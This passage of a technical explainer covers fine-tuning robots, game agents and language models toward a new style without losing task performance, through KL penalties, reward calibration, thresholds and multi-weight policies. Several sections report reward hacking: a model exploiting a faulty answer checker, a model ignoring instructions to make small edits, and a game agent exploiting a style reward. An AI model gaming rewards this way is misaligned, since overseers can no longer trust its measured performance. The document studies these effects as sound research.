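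All three penalties can interfere with a new style because the old actions they preserve include the jerky ones. Wołczyk and colleagues similarly warn that such methods can stop a poor starting policy from improving. An engineer who wants a smoother walk but the same stair-climbing should therefore store mainly situations on stairs.

Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters or methods that train only a few of the weights. Later work on robot models that take in images and language suggests that such models can avoid forgetting. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* found, in line with earlier studies, that low-rank adaptation reduces forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), these robot models learned a series of tasks with little forgetting and no special protection against it. The result depended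 on a large pre-trained model, low-rank adaptation and training on the model's own attempts, and removing any one brought the forgetting back.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes an older case, Video PreTraining, in which fine-tuning without a KL penalty made progress at first and then collapsed.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds that copying a teacher's style can make a model less accurate on its previous task, even if the model already classifies perfectly and the teacher's answers are all correct. This can happen when the teacher prefers a certain style more strongly for one class of answer than for another. In the same analysis, training on a reward for correct answers avoids this loss, but the model never learns the style because the reward ignores it. *RL's Razor* (2025) also finds less forgetting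 with rewards than with copying.

Engineers can also prepare the baseline in advance. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) train a language model so that every policy within a set KL divergence of it also earns a high reward. In their tests, this substantially reduced the loss of safe behaviour during later fine-tuning and preserved accuracy in mathematics. The method only helps a team that can still change how the baseline is trained.

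An average over ordinary test episodes can hide this kind of forgetting if few episodes reach the rare situations where it occurs. An engineer can detect it by starting test episodes in those situations. For NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues had AutoAscend play until it reached a chosen level, saved 200 such games, and let each agent continue from those saves.

### A sudden change of reward

Many training algorithms estimate how much future reward each action will bring. If the engineer replaces the task reward with a style reward all at once, these estimates still reflect the old reward, and the agent may lose good behaviour while it corrects them. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, found that this often caused a large drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning.

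Their method, ALIGN-GAP, gives game agents the style of recorded play. It first trains a reward model to prefer short sequences from the recordings to sequences from the agent. It then calibrates the score R of a sequence τ by subtracting the score that the original agent's actions would have earned in the same situations:

$$R_{\text{cal}}(\tau)=R(\tau)-R(\tau')$$

Here τ′ has the same states as τ but the original agent's actions. An agent that hasn't changed gets a calibrated reward of zero, so it earns nothing for good habits it already had. This also gives the style reward a sensible zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide. The training reward then moves gradually from the task reward to the calibrated style reward:

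$$R_{\text{train}}=(1-\alpha_t)\,r_{\text{task}}+\alpha_t\,R_{\text{cal}}$$

The weight α_t rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

An abrupt change can erase nearly all of an agent's task performance, even when the new style doesn't require any loss. In one test, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah scored 103 on its original reward before fine-tuning. The recordings of the new style came from a robot whose reward gave more weight to forward movement, and that robot scored 105 on the original reward. After fine-tuning directly on the reward model, HalfCheetah scored about zero. With ALIGN-GAP, it scored 104.

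Liu and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. On each of twelve tasks, they ranked nine agents by how close each agent came to the recorded robot on the reward that had shaped the robot's style. The average rank was 1.25 for the full method, 2.9 without calibration and 5.4 without the gradual change, so the gradual change mattered more than calibration.

Raising α_t steadily gives the task reward half of the weight on average, so the benefit may come partly from continued practice at the task. A faster schedule gave the task reward only about a fifth of the weight and worked nearly as well on HalfCheetah, which suggests that the agent doesn't need a long transition, at least in this environment.

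Liu and colleagues measured how close each agent's task return came to that of the recorded play, and ALIGN-GAP came closest on 17 of 21 tasks. If the recordings score badly, an agent has to score badly too to succeed by this measure. In one version of Pac-Man, the baseline scored 2,252 and the recordings 148. ALIGN-GAP brought the agent down to about 282, which counted as a win because every other method stayed further from 148. The 17 wins therefore don't show how often ALIGN-GAP preserved task performance. Liu and colleagues also point out that a similar score doesn't prove a similar style.

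The recordings are also only a stand-in for human play. The simulated robot recordings came from other agents trained on altered rewards, and the Atari recordings came from a public dataset that software sorted into groups. Each style had just ten episodes.

The experiments do support starting from a trained agent. Liu and colleagues also trained robots on the style from scratch, for as many steps as the baseline training and fine-tuning combined. These robots matched the recordings less closely than the fine-tuned ones on 10 of 12 tasks. An engineer who wants to keep the task performance can use the same gradual change but stop it before α_t reaches 1, when the task return approaches the threshold.

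### Training too hard on the style score

Over-optimisation happens because even a reward model that fits people's comparisons well is accurate only for behaviour like the clips they judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how, as training progresses, a language model's answers look less and less like those in the comparisons, and the reward model becomes inaccurate.

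Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known measurements of reward overoptimization in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained another reward model to imitate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold reward first rose in proportion to √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then fell. During the rise, doubling the improvement took four times the KL divergence. The imitating model's reward kept rising throughout, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

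Over-optimising the style score can worsen the style and also waste task performance. Suppose a robot gives up 5 points of task return to raise its style score from 6 to 8, but people see no improvement in its movement. If the engineer has set a threshold for task return, fine-tuning can't push the return below it, but may still lower it to that threshold for a style that nobody wants.

Ackermann and colleagues reduce the problem without collecting new comparisons by refitting the reward model with more weight on old answers that the current policy would be likely to produce. This can't help much once the policy produces answers unlike any of the old ones. At that point, the only way to find out whether people like the new answers is to collect fresh judgements.

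Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how to collect those judgements using little of an expert's time. They trained two language models, Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. A weaker model did most of the scoring, and they used the expert's written feedback to correct it.

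Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 judgements. Ye and Benton used these gains as the standard for methods that need fewer judgements. Training on the uncorrected weak scorer over-optimised within a few hundred steps. Even at its best point before the decline, it achieved only 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for plans.

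In one version of Ye and Benton's method, the weak scorer follows a written marking guide based on the expert's feedback. Every 50 training steps, the expert judges about 100 new answers. If its scores have fallen significantly, training stops and the guide is updated. Ye and Benton check this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. For stories, the method achieved up to 35% of the possible gain with about one fiftieth of the expert judgements, but nearly all the improvement came before the first update. For plans, it also reached about 35%, which was no better than the uncorrected scorer.

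Fine-tuning the weak scorer on the expert's feedback worked much better. This version collects new feedback at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a decline. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of the gain with 3 times fewer. For plans, it achieved the full gain with 10 times fewer. The expert's reasons were important, because a scorer trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update.

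These tests had no coded task reward, so they don't measure how much task performance the method would preserve. They cover two writing tasks with one or two training runs per method, and the expert was a language model. For robots, the equivalent of written feedback would be a rater's explanation of why one gait looks better, but nobody has shown that this works as well.

More rounds of feedback probably bring diminishing returns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports an analysis by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation but improved performance less with each round. An engineer should therefore save policies at regular intervals, so that they can return to an earlier one if people prefer its clips to the latest ones.

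### Finding the cause

The engineer should try a smaller style weight before looking for any of these faults, because a weight that is too large can lower task return even when the reward model and training are sound. If the problem remains, the engineer can use its symptoms to decide which fault to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shows the style but no longer tries to finish the task | The reward model has lost the task | Score old clips of successes and failures with the new reward model |
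| The agent does well early in an episode but fails in later or rarer situations | The policy has forgotten situations it stopped meeting | Start the agent and the baseline directly in those situations and compare them |
| Task performance drops sharply as soon as fine-tuning starts | The reward changed too abruptly | Repeat the run with a style weight that rises slowly from zero |
| The style score keeps rising but people like the behaviour less | Training has over-optimised the reward model | Ask people to compare new clips with clips from an earlier saved policy |

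## Fine-tuning while the task reward can still be computed

If the task reward can still be computed, a team can keep training the agent on it while the agent learns the style. This reduces the risk that the agent forgets the task, but its task return can still fall a long way if the task and style rewards conflict. The simplest method adds the two rewards with a fixed weight and doesn't limit that fall. Another method sets a minimum task return and shifts weight back to the task as the return approaches or drops below it. A newer method trains one policy on many weights at once, so users can see how much task return they would lose at each degree of style before they choose one.

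### Adding a language reward to a correctness reward

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and a required format. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, the company therefore added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language:

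$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

It added this number directly to the other rewards.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer with 70% of its reasoning in the target language then earns 1.7, while a wrong answer reasoned entirely in that language earns 1. The language reward can't exceed 1, so a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one. But training can still lower average accuracy. If raising a model's language consistency from 70% to 100% reduced its accuracy by 20 percentage points, its average reward would rise by 0.1, and training would reinforce the change.

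DeepSeek-AI measured a small loss in performance when it tested the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the model's language consistency stable during training, whereas consistency gradually worsened without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The company accepted the lower scores because the output was easier to read. The test doesn't show how the reward affected the full-sized model's scores.

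The loss of accuracy may be larger in languages that a model knows less well. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) finds that this kind of training makes a model's reasoning revert to the language that dominated its pre-training. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the language reward when training a small multilingual model raised its accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, since a model trained mostly on English text may reason better in English.

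DeepSeek-AI was more cautious with a learned reward. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by the earlier model DeepSeek-V3, and kept scoring mathematics, coding and logic with written rules. The second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but it used the learned reward only in the last 400 because longer training on it could lead to over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example in which the reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces programming problems. A reward that counts words has fewer errors to exploit, although a model could still raise it by padding its reasoning.

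*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division for a model that handles images and text. The model receives a reward for correctness on checkable tasks and a learned preference reward with added penalties on open-ended tasks. This stops style from outweighing correctness on any single question, but all the questions train the same network, so a faulty style reward on open-ended questions can still change how the model solves checkable ones.

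Keeping some checkable rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that task performance will survive. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a language model on the scores of a learned judge of helpfulness. The judge was not given the model's hidden reasoning, so the length of that reasoning drifted. A length bonus drove the reasoning to zero. A two-sided length target still shortened it by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points, and mixing checkable rewards back in did not work. The paper recommends penalizing lengths outside a permitted range and giving no reward for length within it. Kim and colleagues' limits on a robot's posture work in much the same way. Both methods leave the agent free to do what the task needs within the range.

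### Multiplying the rewards

When the rewards are added, a model can earn something for style even if its answer is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply them instead:

$$R = c\times D$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. The discriminator trains alongside the language model and learns to distinguish the model's answers from human ones, much as in adversarial motion priors.

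The method was tested on repairing faulty Python programs, where an answer is correct if the repaired program passes its tests. People usually change as little as possible when they fix a bug. A model trained only on the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to. Training on the product of the test reward and the discriminator's score raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone, and kept the edits about as small as people's. A model trained only on the discriminator made small edits but didn't become more accurate.

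In another experiment, the program that checked the answers was deliberately faulty. Training on that program alone taught the model to exploit the fault, while training on the product raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little exploitation. Human examples can therefore make up for some errors in a task reward. Neither experiment started from a model that was already near its best, so they show that a model can improve at a task while learning a style, but not that it can maintain near-maximum performance. The repair experiment measured style by the size of the edit, which is only part of what a programmer would want.

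Multiplying the task reward by the style score D avoids the need to choose a weight, but it still fixes how much accuracy can be traded for style. The average reward equals the share of correct answers multiplied by the average style score of those answers. Suppose rewriting a program succeeds 90% of the time with a style score of 0.3, while a small edit succeeds 60% of the time with a score of 0.5. The average rewards are 0.27 and 0.30, so training favours the small edit even though its success rate is 30 percentage points lower. If the formula used 1 + D instead of D, the averages would be 1.17 and 0.90, and training would favour rewriting.

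If the style score were negative, a correct answer would earn less than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues therefore use a score that is always positive and never exceeds 1. Scores from reward models learned from comparisons don't meet this condition, because their zero point is arbitrary. An engineer would first have to convert them to a range such as 0 to 1, and the conversion would affect how much accuracy the model gives up for style.

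### Letting the task return set the weight

Aytemiz and colleagues designed a workflow for game studios in which the designer chooses a task threshold and a program adjusts the weight between the task and style rewards. An engineer first trains the agent on the task. The designer then chooses between clips of the agent, and the agent trains further on the task reward and a style reward learned from these choices. The process repeats with clips from the updated agent.

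Microsoft Research's blog post *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes experiments in which an agent had to go round two walls to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The agent learned to scrape along the walls. The researchers played the part of a designer who wanted a more central path. When the style reward had too much weight, the agent moved to the spot furthest from the walls instead of going to the goal. With a better balance between the style and task rewards, 50 comparisons were enough to produce the behaviour they wanted.

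Their scheduler changes the style weight as the task return changes. Write J₀ for the return at the start of fine-tuning, J for the current return and τ for the threshold. The post describes a linear scale, which corresponds to

$$w=w_{\max}\,\frac{J-\tau}{J_0-\tau}$$

with w kept between 0 and w_max. If the return starts at 150 and the threshold is 130, the style reward has its full weight at 150, half of it at 140 and none at 130. An agent that gives up too much of the task therefore loses its incentive for style until it recovers.

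The researchers tried five thresholds between 150 and 110. In each run, the return started at 150 and fell to about the threshold, and the agent kept further from the walls when the threshold was lower. With a threshold of 150, it stayed close to the walls because it had no task return to give up. An engineer would want a threshold to work this way, but the task was very simple, and the researchers measured style by the average distance from the nearest wall, which is easy to write as a formula. They say the workflow still needs a user study.

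A designer can understand the threshold if the task reward has a clear meaning. For example, with a penalty of 1 per second, a threshold of −15 means the agent must reach the goal within 15 seconds. The scheduler can handle negative returns because it uses only the differences between returns.

The post also explains the potential-based shaping that Aytemiz and colleagues mention without giving a formula. At each step, the researchers subtracted the previous step's style reward from the current one. This turned the style reward itself into a difference of potentials, even though they also adjusted its weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, only 1% of the ordinary style reward remains, apart from terms for the first and last states, so a fully trained agent should have almost no reason to avoid the walls. The trained agents avoided them anyway, perhaps because the remaining 1% was enough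 with a large weight, or because training ended before the agents had fully adapted to the reward.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Wen and colleagues built a more general version of this control into ConsMimic, their method for teaching robots a style from recorded movement. Its threshold is α times v*, where v* is the best average task value seen so far and "value" means the expected discounted return. The method alternates between the two halves of this problem:

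$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; v_{\text{style}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(v_{\text{task}}(\pi)-\alpha v^{*}\big)$$

λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty for breaking the limit. When the task value is below the threshold, the bracket is negative, so the step that minimises over λ raises λ and gives the task more weight. When the task value is above the threshold, the same step lowers λ and gives style more relative weight.

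In practice, training goes through these steps:

1. The policy trains on the task reward alone until it stops improving, and its average task value becomes the first v*.
2. The robot moves under the current policy, and the program computes a task reward and a style reward for every step. For the robot arm, the style reward measures how closely the arm follows a recorded path. For walking robots, it comes from a discriminator.
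3. Two critics, which are networks that predict future reward, estimate how much better each action was than expected. One critic does this for the task and the other for the style. These estimates are called advantages, and the method rescales both sets to a common scale.
4. The policy learns from a weighted average of the two advantages, σ(λ)A_task + (1 − σ(λ))A_style, where σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)).
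5. The multiplier rises if the task value is below αv* and falls if it is above.
6. At intervals, the program raises v* if the policy has done better than before.

The function σ keeps the task's weight below 1 however large λ becomes. A λ of 0 gives the task half the weight, and a λ of 2 gives it 88%. If λ stays at or above 0, as the formula requires, style never gets more than half. Wen and colleagues accept that this version may not solve the constrained problem exactly in exchange for more stable training.

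Separate critics help because the weight λ keeps changing. A single critic for the weighted sum would be out of date after every change, a smaller version of the problem Liu and colleagues had when they switched rewards abruptly. With two critics, both predictions remain useful when λ changes. The style critic also learns during the warm-up, before style influences the policy, so its predictions are no longer random when the policy starts using them. Rescaling the advantages keeps the arbitrary scale of a learned style reward from affecting the balance between task and style.

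The multiplier doesn't guarantee that every policy during training meets the threshold. It rises only after the task value has dropped too low, and the task value then takes time to recover. In a case like the delivery robot's, where a small change in weight causes a large change in behaviour, training could keep swinging between a policy that meets the threshold and one that doesn't. The engineer should test saved policies separately and keep one that meets the threshold.

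Wen and colleagues tried ConsMimic on six simulated tasks, all with recordings that fitted the task imperfectly:

| Task | What the robot has to do | What the recordings show | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Reach a target efficiently | A wavy path | 0.9 |
| ANYmal-D, forwards | Follow commands of up to 3 m/s | Mostly forward trotting | 0.7 |
| ANYmal-D, sideways | Follow commands of up to 2 m/s | Mostly forward trotting | 0.7 |
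| GR1 humanoid, flat ground | Walk at 0.5 to 2 m/s | Movement on flat ground | 0.9 |
| GR1 humanoid, stairs | Walk at the same speeds on steps of 5 to 27 cm | Movement on flat ground | 0.9 |
| GR1 humanoid, stepping stones | Walk at the same speeds over gaps of 10 to 20 cm | Movement on flat ground | 0.9 |

The ConsMimic paper compares its method with training on the task alone and with fixed style weights of 0.2 and 0.5, training each five times. ConsMimic's task rewards were close to those of the task-only policies. It imitated the recordings more closely than all the others except the policies with a style weight of 0.5, which failed on stairs and stepping stones.

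The comparison included only two fixed weights, and a weight of 0.3 might have worked as well as ConsMimic on some tasks. The results are therefore stronger evidence that ConsMimic saves a search for the right weight than that it finds policies no fixed weight could produce. The method still needs some tuning, since Wen and colleagues chose a different α for ANYmal-D than for the other robots. An α of 0.7 allowed ANYmal-D to lose 30% of its task value, but it stayed close to the task-only policy. The threshold probably had little effect there, because the style required little loss of task value.

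The choice of α mattered more for the Franka arm, which followed the wavy path more closely each time the team lowered α. This gives useful control over the trade-off, but the result comes from one task where efficiency and style obviously conflict.

Protecting task performance doesn't ensure a good style. When the recordings fitted the task badly, the walking robots tended to repeat one part of the stride instead of the whole cycle. Wen and colleagues reduced this by scoring each movement together with its mirror image. For the humanoid on stairs, this raised a symmetry score from 0.741 to 0.811, where 1 is perfect.

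On the real ANYmal-D, the paper reports a 14.5% saving in mechanical energy, from 1,337 to 1,143 joules, but this difference could be due to chance. The robot ran forwards and back at 2 metres per second for eight rounds. If each round counts as one measurement for each controller, the standard error of the difference is about 240 joules, which is more than the 194 joules saved. Each foot also spent longer in the air, which is better evidence that the style carried over to the real robot.

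ConsMimic could also use a style reward learned from comparisons, but the experiments don't test this. Unlike a discriminator, which keeps learning as the robot's behaviour changes, this reward model would stay the same until people judged new clips. If training over-optimised it, the threshold would limit the damage to the task, but people would still need to check the style.

### What 90% of the best permits

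A threshold stated as a fraction α of the best return depends on where the reward's zero lies. With a best return of 1,000, an α of 0.9 permits a loss of 100. If a programmer adds 1,000 to every return, the policies rank as before, but the best return is now 2,000 and the same α permits a loss of 200. A bonus for every step that a robot stays upright, for example, can easily have this effect unintentionally, because it adds the same amount to the return of every policy that never falls.

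Penalties lower the total and create a second problem, because smoother movement can make up for worse control of speed. In ConsMimic, ANYmal-D earns up to 1.5 per step for following commands and loses reward for torque, joint acceleration, abrupt actions and other faults. If these penalties average 0.5 for the best policy, its total is 1.0, and an α of 0.7 permits a loss of 0.3, all of which could come from following the commands less accurately. If the new style is also calmer and reduces the penalties to 0.3, the robot can lose 0.5 on the commands and still meet the threshold of 0.7.

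An engineer can avoid both problems by setting the threshold on the quantity that customers care about, such as the average error in speed, in its own units. If only a total return is available, the engineer can measure it from the return J_ref of a simple reference policy, such as one that stands still:

$$\tau=J_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,(J^{*}-J_{\text{ref}})$$

Adding 1,000 to every return now raises the threshold by 1,000, so the permitted loss doesn't change. The formula also works when all the returns are negative, provided the best policy does better than the reference.

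Noise in the measurements can make the threshold too strict. ConsMimic raises v* whenever the measured task value exceeds it and never lowers it, so a lucky measurement affects the rest of training. Suppose a policy's true average is 1,000 and each measurement has a standard error of 20. The highest of 100 independent measurements will be about 1,050 on average. With α at 0.9, the threshold is then 945 instead of 900, so the policy can lose only 55 instead of 100. With α at 0.95, the threshold is 997.5, which leaves almost no room for style.

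This error protects task performance, but it can make a style appear to reduce task reward more than it does. Wen and colleagues argue that the threshold stays achievable because it comes from performance the policy has already shown, but this is strictly true only if the measurements are exact. Measuring each policy over 25 times as many episodes would reduce the standard error in the example to 4 and the excess in v* to about 10.

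### One policy for many weights

Fixed weights and thresholds both produce a policy with one degree of style, so a customer who wants a little less of it has to wait for more training. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained policies that take the style weights as an input. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\sum_i \theta_i\,r_{\text{style},i}$$

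where θ_i is the weight on style i. The program draws new weights at the start of each training episode and gives them to the policy and the critic along with the state of the game. The network therefore learns how to act under many different weights, and the user can change them while the agent is playing.

The main test was *Horizon Forbidden West*, an adventure game in which the player fights robotic animals. The 18 style weights favoured particular weapons, traps, close combat with a spear, types of elemental damage, or removing parts of the enemy. In 87% of training episodes, only one style had a nonzero weight. Another 3% had no style reward, and the rest mixed styles at random.

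Learning so many styles would normally take a lot of play. Capobianco and colleagues reduced the amount by using each recorded step five times, once with its original weights and four times with new ones. This is possible because the program can compute the reward for the same action under any weights. Without this reuse, both the win rate and the style got significantly worse. The final training took about three days on one graphics processor, with 100 copies of the game running.

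The team then tested five trained policies in 57,000 battles. With all style weights at zero, the agent won 99.8% of the time. With weights close to their maximum, it won 98% or more with several of the weapon styles, 92% with traps, 88% with the Icestorm Boltblaster weapon and 83% with the spear. In a separate test that varied the weight, the win rate with the spear fell from nearly 100% to 40% as the agent relied on the spear more. That test presumably used tougher enemies, since the 83% was already measured near the maximum weight.

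For five styles, Capobianco and colleagues also trained specialist agents that each learned only one style. The style score in the table is the share of damage that the agent did in the requested way or, for the canister style, the share of canisters that it removed.

| Style | Win rate, shared policy | Win rate, specialist | Style score, shared policy | Style score, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
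| Spear | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Traps | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shock damage | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Removing canisters | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The spear specialist won slightly more often than the shared policy and showed slightly more of the spear style. If the difference is real, about 3 of the 17 points that the shared policy lost to this style were avoidable. The other 14 may be unavoidable, because a spear is a weak weapon against a strong enemy, but a better training method might recover some of them.

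Removing canisters shows the opposite pattern. The specialist won only 65% of its battles, while the shared policy won 96% and removed slightly more canisters, so at least 31 percentage points of the specialist's drop in win rate were avoidable. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles gives the agent better representations of the game or more varied experience. For shock damage, the specialist showed more of the style than the shared policy but lost many more battles, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was avoidable.

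Some failures came from the written style rewards. The agent earned reward for removing parts whether it detached or destroyed them, so it learned to use an explosive weapon that removed several at once. Against the weakest enemy, 57 of 1,140 battles timed out. The team thinks the parts were worth so much more than the enemy's remaining health that the agent chased the enemy around looking for a perfect shot. These timeouts count as failures in the win rate but would not show up in the agent's death rate.

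In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, the user could ask the agent to save fuel or tyres. The strongest setting delayed a pit stop by as much as 60% but made each lap 2 to 3 seconds slower. This hurts task performance if the goal is the fastest lap, but in a long race the time saved on pit stops might make up for the slower laps.

Capobianco and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to walk with three arm positions and a range of step lengths. It met the arm and step requests about 95% of the time and still walked at the required minimum speed. A version without style rewards walked faster, but the extra speed had no value because the task only required the minimum.

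An engineer can easily apply a threshold after training, though this method doesn't enforce one. The engineer tests the policy at many weights and chooses the one that gives the most style while keeping the win rate above, say, 95%. If the customer later prefers more style or more wins, the engineer can choose another weight without retraining. The agent can also switch styles during play. When the team changed the requested weapon mid-battle, the agent selected the new one after an average of 3.5 actions (about 0.7 seconds) and still won nearly every battle.

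The evidence is less direct for an agent that is already trained. Capobianco and colleagues included hand-written style rewards in the training itself. A reward learned from comparisons could replace one of these, but the policy would then explore many weights on it, including high weights that make over-optimisation more likely. Data from the existing agent may also not be enough to add the styles later. The team cites work by Nauman and colleagues, who trained a policy of this kind on data from an agent that pursued only the main task. The policy did poorly on the additional rewards until they fine-tuned it.

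## Fine-tuning when only the trained policy is left

An engineer may have a trained policy but no way to compute the task reward, for example because a supplier delivered the network without its training set-up, or because the policy learned by copying people and never had a task reward. If the engineer then trains the policy on the style reward alone, nothing in the training preserves its task performance. The usual protection is to penalise behaviour that was unlikely under the old policy. How well this works depends on whether the old policy's usual behaviour reflects what the task needs.

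### The KL penalty

The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence between the new policy π and the old policy π₀:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here x stands for each behaviour the agent could choose. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours behaviour that was rare before. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If S(x) is the style score of behaviour x, the engineer looks for the policy that maximises

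$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[S(x)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When the agent makes a single choice, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{S(x)/\beta}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This kind of fine-tuning multiplies each behaviour's old probability by a factor that grows with the behaviour's style score. A smaller β makes these factors differ more. A behaviour with a probability of zero stays at zero, so the fine-tuning can only change how common existing behaviours are.

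Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example chooses at random among its four behaviours. It picks A (fast and jerky) on 90% of runs, B (equally fast but steadier) on 8%, C (smooth and slightly slower) on 1.5%, and D (very smooth but too slow for many deliveries) on 0.5%. The formula then gives these results:

| β | A | B | C | D | Task return | Style score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
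| Before fine-tuning | 90% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 99.7 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 98.9 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 49.1% | 19.6% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 93.4 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 6.8% | 25.8% | 63.5% | 73.6 | 0.88 | 3.68 |

At β = 0.2, the robot has an average style score of 0.48 and has lost more than 6 points of task return. All of that loss was avoidable, because always choosing B would give a style score of 0.5 and a return of 100. The penalty discourages B because the old policy rarely chose it, even though B does the job as well as A. For the same reason, it discourages D, but only a little more strongly than C, although D is far worse for deliveries. The old policy chose C three times as often as D, but D's higher style score outweighs this once β drops below about 0.18.

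The strength of the penalty also depends on how much randomness the old policy had. A robot's policy usually outputs an average command μ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the average from μ₀ to μ and leaves σ unchanged, the divergence at that step is (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ²). Moving a joint command by 0.1 gives 0.5 nats if σ is 0.1, but 12.5 nats if σ is 0.02. The same β therefore keeps a policy with little noise much closer to its original commands, whether or not the task requires that precision.

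### How much loss the penalty allows

A small divergence does limit how far the task return can fall. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the probability of any event can differ between the two policies by at most √(KL/2). If returns always lie within a known range, then

$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi_0)-J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\;\le\;(\text{highest return}-\text{lowest return})\times\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

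For the delivery robot at β = 0.5, the divergence is about 0.053 and the returns range from 60 to 100, so the return can fall by at most 6.5 points. It actually falls by 0.8. The limit is loose because it covers the worst case, in which all the probability that shifts goes from the best behaviour to the worst.

The limit soon becomes useless for an agent that makes many choices in a row, because the divergence for an episode is the sum of the divergences at its steps. If a robot's policy diverges by 0.053 nats at every step, the total passes 2 nats after 38 steps, or little more than a second at thirty actions per second. Pinsker's inequality then no longer rules out a fall across the return's entire range. To keep the original limit over 1,000 steps, the average divergence per step would have to be about 0.00005 nats.

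Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, prove a more exact result for one kind of policy. Many training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Let α be the size of the bonus, and let J_soft be the task return with the bonus included. Their lemma compares an expert with a learner, but the algebra also applies to a new policy and the old one it came from. If the old policy is optimal for the task reward and bonus together, then

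$$J_{\text{soft}}(\pi_0)-J_{\text{soft}}(\pi)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{D}_{KL}$$

The last factor is the average divergence per step in the situations that the new policy reaches. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, and with 0.999 it is 1,000. The same small deviation at each step therefore has ten times the effect when the agent's return depends on a future ten times as long. In practice, the engineer may not know α, and few trained policies are exactly optimal.

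### Writing in a happier style

Much of the use of this penalty in language models goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They took the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and combined it with a reward model learned from human choices. Their model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, had to continue short passages from books in a style that was either "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". Raters saw four continuations of each passage and picked the best. The reward for a continuation y of passage x was

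$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the learned style reward. On average, the second term equals β times the KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues asked the raters to judge style and relied on the penalty, rather than a separate reward, to keep the text coherent and on topic. They therefore describe the penalty as part of the task definition. They expected that a model trained to produce happy text without any such limit would write incoherently.

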